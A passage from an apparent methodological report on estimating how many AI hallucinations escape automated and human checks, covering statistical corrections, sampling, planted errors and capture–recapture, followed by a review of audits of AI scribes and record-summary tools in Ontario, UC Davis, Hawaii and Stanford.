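An error of two percentage points in Sp makes the system look either four times better than it is or much worse. Most flags in the example are false alarms, so the formula gets a small number by subtracting one fairly large number from another. Near the correct values, each point of error in Sp moves the estimated true rate by (1 − π)/(Se + Sp − 1), or about 1.5 points. A point of error in Se moves it by only about 0.06 points, but Se also affects the next step, when the auditor multiplies by 1 − Se to get the undetected rate.

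To estimate Se and Sp, the auditor needs a calibration set, which is a set of outputs that carry both an expert label and the check's verdict. If it contains *m*₁ bad outputs and *m*₀ sound ones, and the check has run on *n* outputs with flagged rate *f*, the variance of the estimated true rate is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that improve the interval for small samples. With 200 bad and 200 sound outputs in the calibration set, the interval in the example is 4% ± 4.5 points, which includes zero. Specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, so using 2,000 sound outputs shrinks the margin to about 1.7 points.

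*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about content moderation, where violations are also rare. Its team sets its validation budget based on how many confirmed negatives it needs. Another way to measure false alarms is to run the check where hallucinations can't occur. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counts citations that match no known publication. Some are ordinary typing or matching errors, so the study uses the rate from before language models as a baseline and attributes only the excess to hallucination.

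#### Borrowed error rates

Taking Se and Sp from a vendor's validation study or last year's audit can make the estimate badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two AI judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models, the estimate from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 33 points lower (95% interval: 19 to 49 points lower).

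The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies every mistake in the numerator. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about agents, because a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads. This is another reason to measure Se and Sp on the system's own outputs, and to remeasure them when the builder changes the model.

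If the estimate is below zero, or the flagged rate is lower than the supposed false-alarm rate, at least one input is wrong or too imprecise. As the table shows, a reasonable-looking estimate does little to prove that the inputs are accurate.

### Checking a random sample of passed outputs

The most direct method is to have experts check a random sample of the outputs that passed the routine check. This requires no estimate of Se or Sp. The share of bad outputs in the sample estimates the residual rate, and multiplying that estimate by the share of all outputs that passed gives the undetected rate.

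A low flagged rate can mean that a check is missing problems, so the undetected rate is needed too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check reported no failures in a batch of 100 rounds, so the dashboard would have shown a flagged rate of zero. A human-led review confirmed 85 problems in the same batch, many of them serious.

In the running example, experts who check 1,000 of the 9,240 passed answers should find about 13 bad ones. For *x* bad outputs among *n*, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, a good 95% interval is the Wilson interval:

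[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Finding 13 errors in a sample of 1,000 gives a residual rate between 0.8% and 2.2%, or between 70 and 204 missed errors in the month. Many people use *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) instead, but that interval has zero width when the sample contains no errors.

If the experts also review all 760 flags and confirm 280, the auditor can complete the table. The true rate is (280 + 120)/10,000, or 4%, with an interval from 3.5% to 4.8%. The check's sensitivity is 280/400, or 70%, with an interval from 58% to 80%. Its specificity is almost exactly 95%. This method takes 1,760 expert checks and uses no figures from other systems.

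If the sample overrepresents some passed outputs, the auditor has to weight the results, as with any stratified sample. The 3.2% estimate for accepted claims in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* is (289/300) × (2/89) for the claims the second model hadn't disputed, plus (11/300) × (3/11) for those it had. Pooling the 100 claims without weights would have given 5%. The estimate depends on only a few errors, so one more among the 89 undisputed claims would have raised it to 4.2%, or about 150 more wrong claims across everything the system accepted.

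This method assumes that every passed output had a known chance of selection and that the experts recognise errors. The first assumption may not hold if logs are missing, especially if the missing logs cluster in one task or one week, and the second may not hold if the experts disagree with each other.

### When the sample contains no errors

If each output has probability *p* of being bad, a random sample of *n* outputs contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no bad outputs in *n* checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 rules out rates above about 1% at that confidence level, but it is compatible with a rate of 0.5%, or 50 bad outputs in every 10,000.

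The company Pieces Technologies claimed a rate of one error in 100,000 for severe hallucinations in its clinical summaries. Supporting such a claim takes about 300,000 checks without an error. At ten minutes per check, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single error in the sample raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which increases the number of checks needed to about 470,000.

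The rule also assumes that the reviewer would catch every error and that the outputs are independent. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the limit after 300 checks that find no errors rises from 1% to 1.25%. Three hundred claims from 30 answers provide less evidence than 300 claims from 300 answers, because errors cluster within answers.

Researchers are working on ways to measure rare failures with fewer labels. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates that match direct counts down to rates of a few in 100,000, using batches of 1,024 labelled outputs. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets. But part of the evaluation used programming tasks, where running the code shows whether an output failed. An auditor of clinical notes has no such automatic test and usually can't rerun a vendor's model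 at will.

### Planting errors

An auditor can estimate a check's sensitivity (Se) directly by planting errors. If the check catches *k* of *K* planted errors, Se is about *k*/*K*. If it also catches *c* natural errors, confirmed by experts, it missed an estimated *c*(1 − Se)/Se natural errors.

In the example, an auditor plants 100 errors and the check catches 70. If it also catches 280 natural errors that experts confirm, it has missed an estimated 280 × 0.30/0.70 = 120. The 95% interval for a sensitivity of 70 in 100 runs from 60% to 78%, so the number missed could be from about 79 to 184. This method doesn't need the check's specificity, because the experts have already removed the false alarms.

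The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. If the check catches 70% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, the 280 natural errors it caught are half the total, and it missed 280 rather than 120. The mix of error types also affects the estimate. If the check catches 90% of wrong numbers and 50% of unsupported additions, and the auditor plants the two types in equal amounts, the measured sensitivity is 70%. But if four fifths of natural errors are additions, the real sensitivity is 58%, and the check missed about 203 errors.

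Sensitivity does vary this much between types. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from published documents, then asked a language model to check the data. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random pieces of text. It missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. An auditor should therefore report a separate sensitivity for each type and weight the types by how common they are. The errors found in the sample of passed outputs are a better guide to how common each type is than the errors already caught, which overrepresent the types that are easy to catch.

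*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers a useful method for planting errors. The researchers altered manuscripts by changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place, strengthening "performs comparably" to "consistently surpasses", and reversing conclusions. Each error was subtle enough to pass as natural, but a careful reader could prove it wrong because the correct information remained elsewhere in the text.

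The checker must not know how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the prompt supplied the number. Its score for finding the actual errors barely changed, from 0.201 to 0.202. People who know that a batch contains ten planted errors may likewise stop searching after flagging ten.

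Catch rates that vary widely between types of planted error, or between errors written by different people, suggest that the overall figure depends on the auditor's choices. An auditor who has also sampled the passed outputs can compare the estimates from the two methods. If the estimate is 120 missed errors from planting and 300 from sampling, the planted errors were probably too easy to catch.

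### Comparing two reviewers

When two reviewers search the same outputs independently, the overlap between their findings shows how much each of them misses. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

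Reviewer A finds 30 hallucinations and reviewer B finds 24, with 18 in common. A found 18 of B's 24, which suggests that A catches 75% of all the errors. If so, the 30 that A found are 75% of the total, and the total is 40. In general, the estimated total is

*N* = *N*_A × *N*_B / *N*_AB = 30 × 24/18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so both missed about 4.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, warn that this formula is misleading for small numbers. If B found nothing that A hadn't already found, it says that no errors remain, and if the two lists don't overlap, it gives infinity. A common correction by Chapman, *N* = (*N*_A + 1)(*N*_B + 1)/(*N*_AB + 1) − 1, gives 39.8 here. Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate is often too low and derive an average for the number both missed:

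(*N*_A − *N*_AB + 1)(*N*_B − *N*_AB + 1)/(*N*_AB − 2) = 13 × 7/16 = 5.7

Their formula for the standard deviation gives 4.0. An auditor who reports "about 4 missed" should add that the number could easily be zero or ten.

All of these formulas assume that every error is equally easy to find and that neither reviewer influences the other. Real errors vary in difficulty, which can make the estimate of missed errors far too low. If half of 60 errors are easy and half are hard, and two reviewers each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each reviewer finds 30, with about 25 in common. Together they find about 35. The formula gives a total of about 37, which implies that they missed one or two errors when they actually missed about 25.

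Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true count was known. Theodoro ran agents' recorded actions through a test system whose logging components kept failing, while a separate ledger counted every action, and estimated how many actions were missing from all the logs. When the estimate used only two logs that tended to lose records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 usable runs. The estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of about 300 to 350 actions. After Theodoro added a different kind of record, the system's final state, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs.

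In simulations with a different version of the method, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true value only 19% of the time, but they were barely wider than before, and nothing in the result revealed the problem. An auditor should therefore give the two reviewers different evidence or methods, rather than run the same AI judge twice. For example, one reviewer could start from the answer and the other from the source.

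If the auditor mistakes two different errors for the same one, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. False findings usually inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out a simple case in which one list is complete and the other contains false items. The estimate then equals the true total divided by the second list's precision, so a list with 20% false findings inflates the total by 25%. Experts should remove false findings before anyone counts the overlap.

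A small overlap makes the estimate unstable and widens its interval. The interval doesn't account for dependence between the reviewers, which usually makes the estimate too low, so the result is best read as a minimum.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few expert ones

An AI judge can label every output cheaply, while experts can label only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of labels. The auditor takes the judge's flagged rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error, measured on outputs that the experts also labelled:

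π = (flagged rate on the large set) − (judge's flagged rate − experts' rate on the small set)

If the judge flags 7.8% of 1,000 answers and experts flag 4.1% of the same answers, the judge overstates the rate by 3.7 percentage points on that sample. If it flags 7.6% of another 9,000 answers, subtracting 3.7 points gives an estimate of 3.9%. The auditor doesn't need to estimate Se or Sp separately. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' rate and adds λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set). The weight λ is small when the judge is poor.

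*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the basic version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is at least as precise as any other estimator of this general kind. The paper's formulas give these margins for the running example, with 1,000 expert labels and another 9,000 answers that only the judge has labelled.

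| Method | 95% margin around a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.4 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±1.1 points |

The 9,000 machine labels add almost nothing here, and two of the three methods that use them do worse than ignoring them. With a better judge, one with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the tuned margin would fall to about ±0.7 points. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers would have given a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone.

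Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains correct when the share of bad outputs differs between the calibration set and the population, provided that the judge's Se and Sp stay the same. Both papers' recommendations are right for their own settings. If an auditor draws the expert-labelled outputs at random from the population under audit, the two shares match apart from chance, and the auditor should use the tuned version. An auditor who has to reuse an older labelled set needs Rogan–Gladen and must accept the risks of borrowed error rates.

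Related methods use the same two sets of labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a stated limit, so it suits an auditor who is checking a contract or a vendor's claim. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models the failure rate together with the judge's rates of correct and false alarms.

None of these methods helps much with the undetected rate if the judge is also the routine check, because every passed output then has the same machine label. The auditor could use a numerical risk score or a different judge to identify which of those outputs are more likely to be bad, and sample them more heavily.

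### Adding a second check

A second check that reads everything the first one passed reduces the undetected rate to

π × (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂*)

where Se₂* is the second check's sensitivity to errors that the first one missed. People often substitute the second check's overall sensitivity, which is correct only if the two checks miss errors independently.

Suppose the second check in the example also has an overall sensitivity of 0.70. If its misses are independent of the first check's, it catches 84 of the remaining 120 errors and leaves 36. With a correlation of 0.4 between the misses, close to what Zhou and Lin and Kohli measured for panels of AI judges, it leaves about 70. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, all 120 remain. In the independent case, a second check with a specificity of 0.95 would add 456 false alarms.

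The cardiology audit allows a rough comparison of the two sensitivities. The second model confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations that the first had flagged. Among claims that the first had accepted, it disputed only about a third of the estimated errors. An auditor who assumed 82% would expect 18% of the missed errors to remain after the second check, when about 68% would. (The second figure depends on only five errors, so it could be well off.)

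Judges often make the same mistakes even when they are different kinds of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items where a decision model had made a confident error. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

The auditor can measure Se₂* by running the second check on errors that the first has already missed, whether planted or found by experts.

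### Errors in the expert labels

Every method above treats someone's judgement as the truth, but that judgement can be wrong. Wrongly rejecting sound outputs distorts the rate most among passed outputs, because few of them contain hallucinations. If 1.3% of passed outputs contain a hallucination, and an expert catches 85% of these but wrongly rejects 1% of sound outputs, the expert will report a rate of 0.013 × 0.85 + 0.987 × 0.01, or 2.1%. Nearly half of the outputs the expert rejects will be sound.

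A second expert can recheck the 21 or so findings from a sample of 1,000 in a day, but should also review a random part of what the first expert approved, without knowing the first expert's verdicts. Rechecking only the findings would remove false ones without recovering missed ones, and in this case would lower the estimate to about 1.1%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human errors also distort the calibration of an AI judge. If the auditor treats fallible labels as the truth, the judge's apparent sensitivity measures agreement with the annotator. The auditor can correct for this if the annotator's error rates are known and the judge's errors are independent of the annotator's. Independence is doubtful when fluent wording leads both to accept the same unsupported sentences.

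Automatic standards have similar problems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used software tests to decide whether AI-written code changes worked. A separate AI reviewer, which saw neither the test results nor the judges' verdicts, disputed the label for 41 of 175 changes that failed the tests but that at least two AI judges accepted. It also disputed the label for 86 of 175 changes that passed the tests but that most judges rejected. The judges and the tests already disagreed in all these cases, so the rates don't apply to the labels in general, and the AI reviewer could be wrong too. But they do show that when a judge disagrees with the reference label, the judge isn't always wrong.

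### What an audit report must state

A reader should be able to recalculate the undetected rate from the report. Fiedler recommends stating whether a rate is raw or corrected, how the auditor calibrated the judge, what uncertainty the interval covers, and the judge's Se, Sp and J. When J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

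If automatic labels contributed to the rate, Adeniji and colleagues also want the report to give the evidence behind those labels and to state whether the detector's question applied, which runs stopped early, and which labels people corrected.

If AI judges did the labelling, the report should state how well they agreed. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, had three language models judge whether chatbots' medical answers advised patients to manage at home, see a doctor, or seek tests or a specialist. Agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.118. Labels from two of the judges supported opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about how the patient's writing style affected the advice.

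For the running example, with expert review of every flag and of 1,000 passed answers, the report would contain the following.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Definition, unit and population | Answers with at least one unsupported claim; all 10,000 answers in one month |
| Flagged rate | 7.6% (760 answers) |
| Flags that experts confirmed | 280 of 760 |
| Passed outputs checked, and how the auditor chose them | 1,000 of 9,240, at random |
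| Errors found among them | 13 |
| Residual rate | 1.3% (95% interval 0.8% to 2.2%) |
| Undetected rate | 1.2% (0.7% to 2.0%) |
| True rate | 4.0% (3.5% to 4.8%) |
| Sensitivity and specificity of the check | 70% (58% to 80%) and 95% |
| Severity of the missed errors | Number in each grade, among the 13 |
| Reliability of the expert labels | Agreement between experts, and labels changed on review |
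| Gaps in the evidence | Missing logs, runs cut off early, outputs that had no chance of selection |
| Versions | Model, prompt, source documents and check |

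## What audits of healthcare AI systems have found

None of the healthcare audits described here measured an undetected rate. Some counted errors in AI drafts before a clinician had corrected them, which roughly indicates how many errors clinicians have to catch. Others asked clinicians to report the errors they noticed, which leaves out the ones they missed. Most of the audits concern either AI scribes, which draft a visit note from a recording of the consultation, or tools that summarise a patient's hospital record.

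### Ontario's test of 20 AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's special report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examines, among other things, how the province chose AI scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy a scribe. During the bidding, it sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health assessed the notes that the vendors sent back. The auditor general's office counted the kinds of error noted in the evaluators' comments but did not repeat the test.

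All 20 approved scribes made errors. Nine invented content that was not in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of those did so in both.

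The figure of nine counts only scribes that fabricated something. A wrong drug name is also a hallucination under the definition given earlier, because the recording doesn't support it. Including the scribes that got a drug name wrong brings the total to between 12 and 20, depending on how many did both.

#### How the scoring treated accuracy

The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. To pass, a vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion. The average approved vendor scored 405, so it would still have passed with a zero for accuracy. (Another 47 points covered templates, languages and similar features, including whether the vendor monitors the accuracy of its notes over time.)

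The auditor general recommended giving accuracy more weight. Supply Ontario disagreed, saying the scored criteria and mandatory requirements together already gave it enough. But vendors only had to declare that they met the mandatory requirements. The agency agreed to set minimum scores, but said this was to emphasise security and privacy and did not mention accuracy. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, written by doctors and published in Healthy Debate, treats this reliance on vendors' own statements as more significant than the hallucinations.

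The vendors also produced the test notes themselves. They ran the recordings offline and signed a statement that nobody had edited the results. Since Supply Ontario required no live demonstration, a vendor could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best note. The auditor general raises this as a risk but doesn't allege that any vendor did it. If some did, their scribes make more errors than the test found.

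#### What two conversations can show

The counts are per vendor, and each vendor submitted two notes. The nine scribes that fabricated content therefore produced between 9 and 18 notes with fabrications out of 40, or 23% to 45%. That range doesn't estimate how often scribes fabricate content in actual use, because the 40 notes came from only two conversations. If one recording contained a passage that was unusually hard for scribes, many of them would have failed on it, and they might do much better on ordinary visits.

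The test provides even less evidence about any single vendor. A scribe that hallucinated in half its notes would have a one in four chance of producing two clean ones. After two clean notes, the exact 95% upper limit on a scribe's hallucination rate is 78% (the rule of three is an approximation for larger samples). A buyer who chose one of the 11 scribes with no recorded fabrication would have had almost no evidence that it was better than the other nine.

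The test does show that products that won approval made serious errors on two short recordings, and so many of them did that bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had happened in testing: "That's not actually in operational use with doctors" (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). According to CP24 (2026), he also said that doctors make the final decisions about prescriptions and that scribes save them around five hours of clerical work a week. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objected that the test covered scribes from 2024 and that newer ones are better.

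Both are right that the audit doesn't measure current use. But Supply Ontario tested these scribes to decide whether doctors should have them, and then approved them. Finding an error in testing protects patients only if someone fixes it before the product goes on sale, and nothing in the audit indicates that Supply Ontario required such fixes for approval. Testing current versions the same way, with several hundred recordings, would answer Falk's objection.

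Crawford's point about final decisions depends on doctors catching the errors. OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to review each note, but the AI scribes were not required to make doctors confirm that they had. The auditor general recommended making confirmation mandatory, and Supply Ontario promised to work with vendors to determine whether that was feasible. Confirmation would show which notes doctors said they had reviewed, but not how many errors they had missed.

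### Counting hallucinations sentence by sentence

Measuring the rate of hallucination requires comparing many notes with what the doctor and patient said. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this for 450 notes based on mock primary care consultations. They recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to each note to check every sentence against the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support. The reviewers rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

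Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying, because a reader who didn't hear the consultation can't tell whether the denial is true. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence meant one hallucinated sentence for every 2.4 notes. If these sentences had occurred independently of one another, about 35% of notes would have contained at least one. The real share was probably lower because the errors clustered. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing each note, and those 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

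The study's omission rate, 3.45%, is the share of transcript sentences that contained relevant information missing from the note, whereas its hallucination rate is a share of note sentences. Each note had an average of 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one that is not apparent from the two percentages. The study classed 17% of omissions as major, or 286 in total, more than three times the number of major hallucinations.

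#### An old model and eighteen set-ups

The model was GPT-4-32k-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that is several generations behind the models available at the end of 2026. The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, some of which had poor results, so it doesn't describe any product. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, and in another, the model revised a note that already contained errors.

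The best set-ups did much better. One produced 3 hallucinations in 25 notes, 2 of them major, and no major omissions. However, the researchers mostly refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to score them, so these set-ups would probably make more errors on new patients. The researchers also all worked for Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of human note-takers. Their main evidence is an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Comparing counts across studies is risky when the reviewers and definitions differ. The experiment with clinician-written notes is a better comparison. It found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions in the clinicians' notes than in the AI notes.

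Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, put the error rate of modern AI scribes at about 1% to 3% and cite this study among their sources. They also warn that such rates depend heavily on what each study counts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A hospital manager who took "1% to 3%" as the share of notes with an error could greatly underestimate how many notes contain one.

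### Pilots in which physicians rated their own notes

Studies of AI scribes in real clinics usually rely on assessments by the physicians who use them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of these drafts (4.7%) for four kinds of error and scored the severity of each error from 0 to 5.

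| Kind of error | Notes affected | Share of 356 | Notes with severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Hallucination here means information that the AI made up and nobody discussed. Accidental inclusions are things somebody said but the scribe misused, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's. Many of those are also unsupported claims, so the rate under the earlier definition lies between 11.5% and 20.8%. It could be higher still, because the results list a severity of 0 as "no concerns", and the 41 notes seem to leave out hallucinations at that level, such as advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave.

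Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought posed a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. These included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan. The physicians noticed no significant errors in the other 94.7%. Taylor and colleagues describe these notes as free from significant errors, but they may contain some that the physicians missed.

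#### Why self-audit counts only detected errors

A physician who overlooks a hallucination while rating a note will record the note as clean. The 11.5% is therefore only the rate that physicians flagged, and nobody measured what share of hallucinations they caught. If they caught only a third of errors, as in the simulation with planted errors, the true rate would be about 35%, but if they caught 90%, it would be about 13%. We can't determine from the pilot which is closer, and the simulation involved a different task.

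Physicians have an advantage over other reviewers because they were in the room. But they rated the notes from memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and more than 21 hours after it for a quarter of the ratings. A physician can easily remember that a patient takes metformin but forget whether the two of them discussed the dose. The physicians were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. If they skipped the survey on busy days, when they also had less time to check notes, the sample would miss some of the days when they were most likely to overlook errors.

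Data on physicians' edits can't be used to measure how many errors they miss. The vendor supplied figures for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of them unedited, but an unedited note may be either correct or unread. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, and some of that difference must come from personal style.

A larger pilot revealed even less about errors. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 providers in Hawaii who used a scribe called Abridge for more than 25,600 notes between December 2024 and February 2025. The providers rated 494 notes for accuracy on a five-point scale. According to the paper's table, 84.6% of these notes got a 4 or 5 (the text has 86.6%) and 4.7% got a 1 or 2. A score of 4 could mean one small invented detail or a clumsy phrase, so the ratings can't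 provide a hallucination rate.

#### Checks against the recording

An auditor could measure what the physicians missed by comparing the same notes with the recordings. Neither pilot did this, though Taylor and colleagues suggest comparisons with transcripts for future work. In the Hawaii pilot, the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so by the third month an auditor could not have checked the first month's notes against them.

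The nearest available comparison is the source-based census by Fox and colleagues, which found a failure in at least 31.3% of notes. Physicians in the Davis pilot reported some kind of error in 32% of notes. The similar rates could mean that physicians miss very little, but they may well be a coincidence, because the studies used different scribes, consultations and lists of errors. They provide no evidence that self-audit misses most errors. To measure how much physicians miss, an organisation would have to give the recordings behind a few hundred self-rated notes to independent reviewers who don't know the ratings.

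### Summaries of hospital records

Tools that summarise a patient's record work from a larger source, sometimes covering many years and several hospitals. Older tests often used records with personal details removed, and those gaps can themselves cause errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 15 of the hallucinations came from the model filling in redacted text, for example by writing "headache" where the original had a gap. This error wouldn't occur with live records, which is one reason to audit tools in actual use.

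#### ChatEHR at Stanford

The most informative live audit examined ChatEHR, a tool that lets clinicians at Stanford Medicine ask questions about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that 1,075 trained users opened about 23,000 sessions in the three months after its launch in September 2025. They checked all 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations from that period.

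Summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims. Shah and colleagues divide these into 0.73 hallucinations, which don't appear in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradict it. The definition given earlier covers both. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. In a July 2025 pilot of 447 summaries, the average was similar, at 2.49.

Summaries made up about 30% of ChatEHR's responses. If the sample was typical, the tool produced roughly 7,100 summaries in those 12 weeks, containing about 16,500 unsupported claims. The model made unsupported claims even though it had been instructed to use only facts in the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with assumptions.

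An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced these counts. The audit program cut each summary into short passages and searched the record for up to 200 similar passages. The judge checked whether those passages supported every clinical fact in the summary, and a second prompt sorted the unsupported facts into the two categories. A claim could fail the check because the search missed the right page, and the judge could also have accepted errors. The main results don't include the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so the 2.33 is a count of flagged facts and could be too high or too low.

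People reviewed some of the errors during the pilot. The most common kinds were events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values or vital signs, actions attributed to the wrong person, and mistaken inferences about the overall plan of care, such as describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. These are plausible errors for a model given thousands of pages written by many people, and some would be hard to spot without checking the record. The judge also graded how much harm each summary could cause, from none to death, but the main results report only the number of errors.

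Users' feedback was more favorable than the audit's findings. About 5% of users rated responses, and 72.6% of ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. A clinician may reasonably like a summary that saves half an hour of reading even if it contains two wrong details, so the hospital would have learned little about those details from the ratings. The audit also covered only summaries, so it has no error rate for direct questions, such as whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy, where a clinician may act on a single claim.

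#### Discharge summaries rated by physicians

Another Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, drafts hospital discharge summaries. According to epocrates, it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked its own drafts for hallucinations and linked each statement to the note it came from. In a ten-week pilot that began in August 2025, it emailed drafts overnight to 11 hospital physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them.

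Stanford University (2026) reports that feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2% (95% interval about 0.6% to 7%). Physicians who rated the unedited drafts saw no potential for harm in 88 summaries, mild potential in 21 and moderate potential in one. These ratings add up to 110, so they must cover a slightly different set of summaries. In the moderate case, the draft said that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment course was complete and the tablets were preventive. Independent reviewers later judged that this omission posed no risk.

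The 2% figure depends on where physicians drew the line between a hallucination and an inaccuracy. If the inaccuracies were claims that the record didn't support, the share of summaries with an unsupported claim would be between 20% and 22%. Clinicians drew a similar line in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, where they found 11 errors in AI summaries of simulated records and labelled only one a hallucination. Clinicians seem to use the word only for pure invention, but an auditor would also count a real drug with the wrong dose.

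The 2% for MedAgentBrief and the 0.73 hallucinations per summary for ChatEHR come from different kinds of checks. Treating physicians judged MedAgentBrief, while an AI judge with access to the whole record judged ChatEHR. MedAgentBrief may be far more accurate, since it had a narrower task and a built-in check, but the difference could come from the tools, the checkers or both. Running the ChatEHR judge on MedAgentBrief's drafts would help to separate these explanations.

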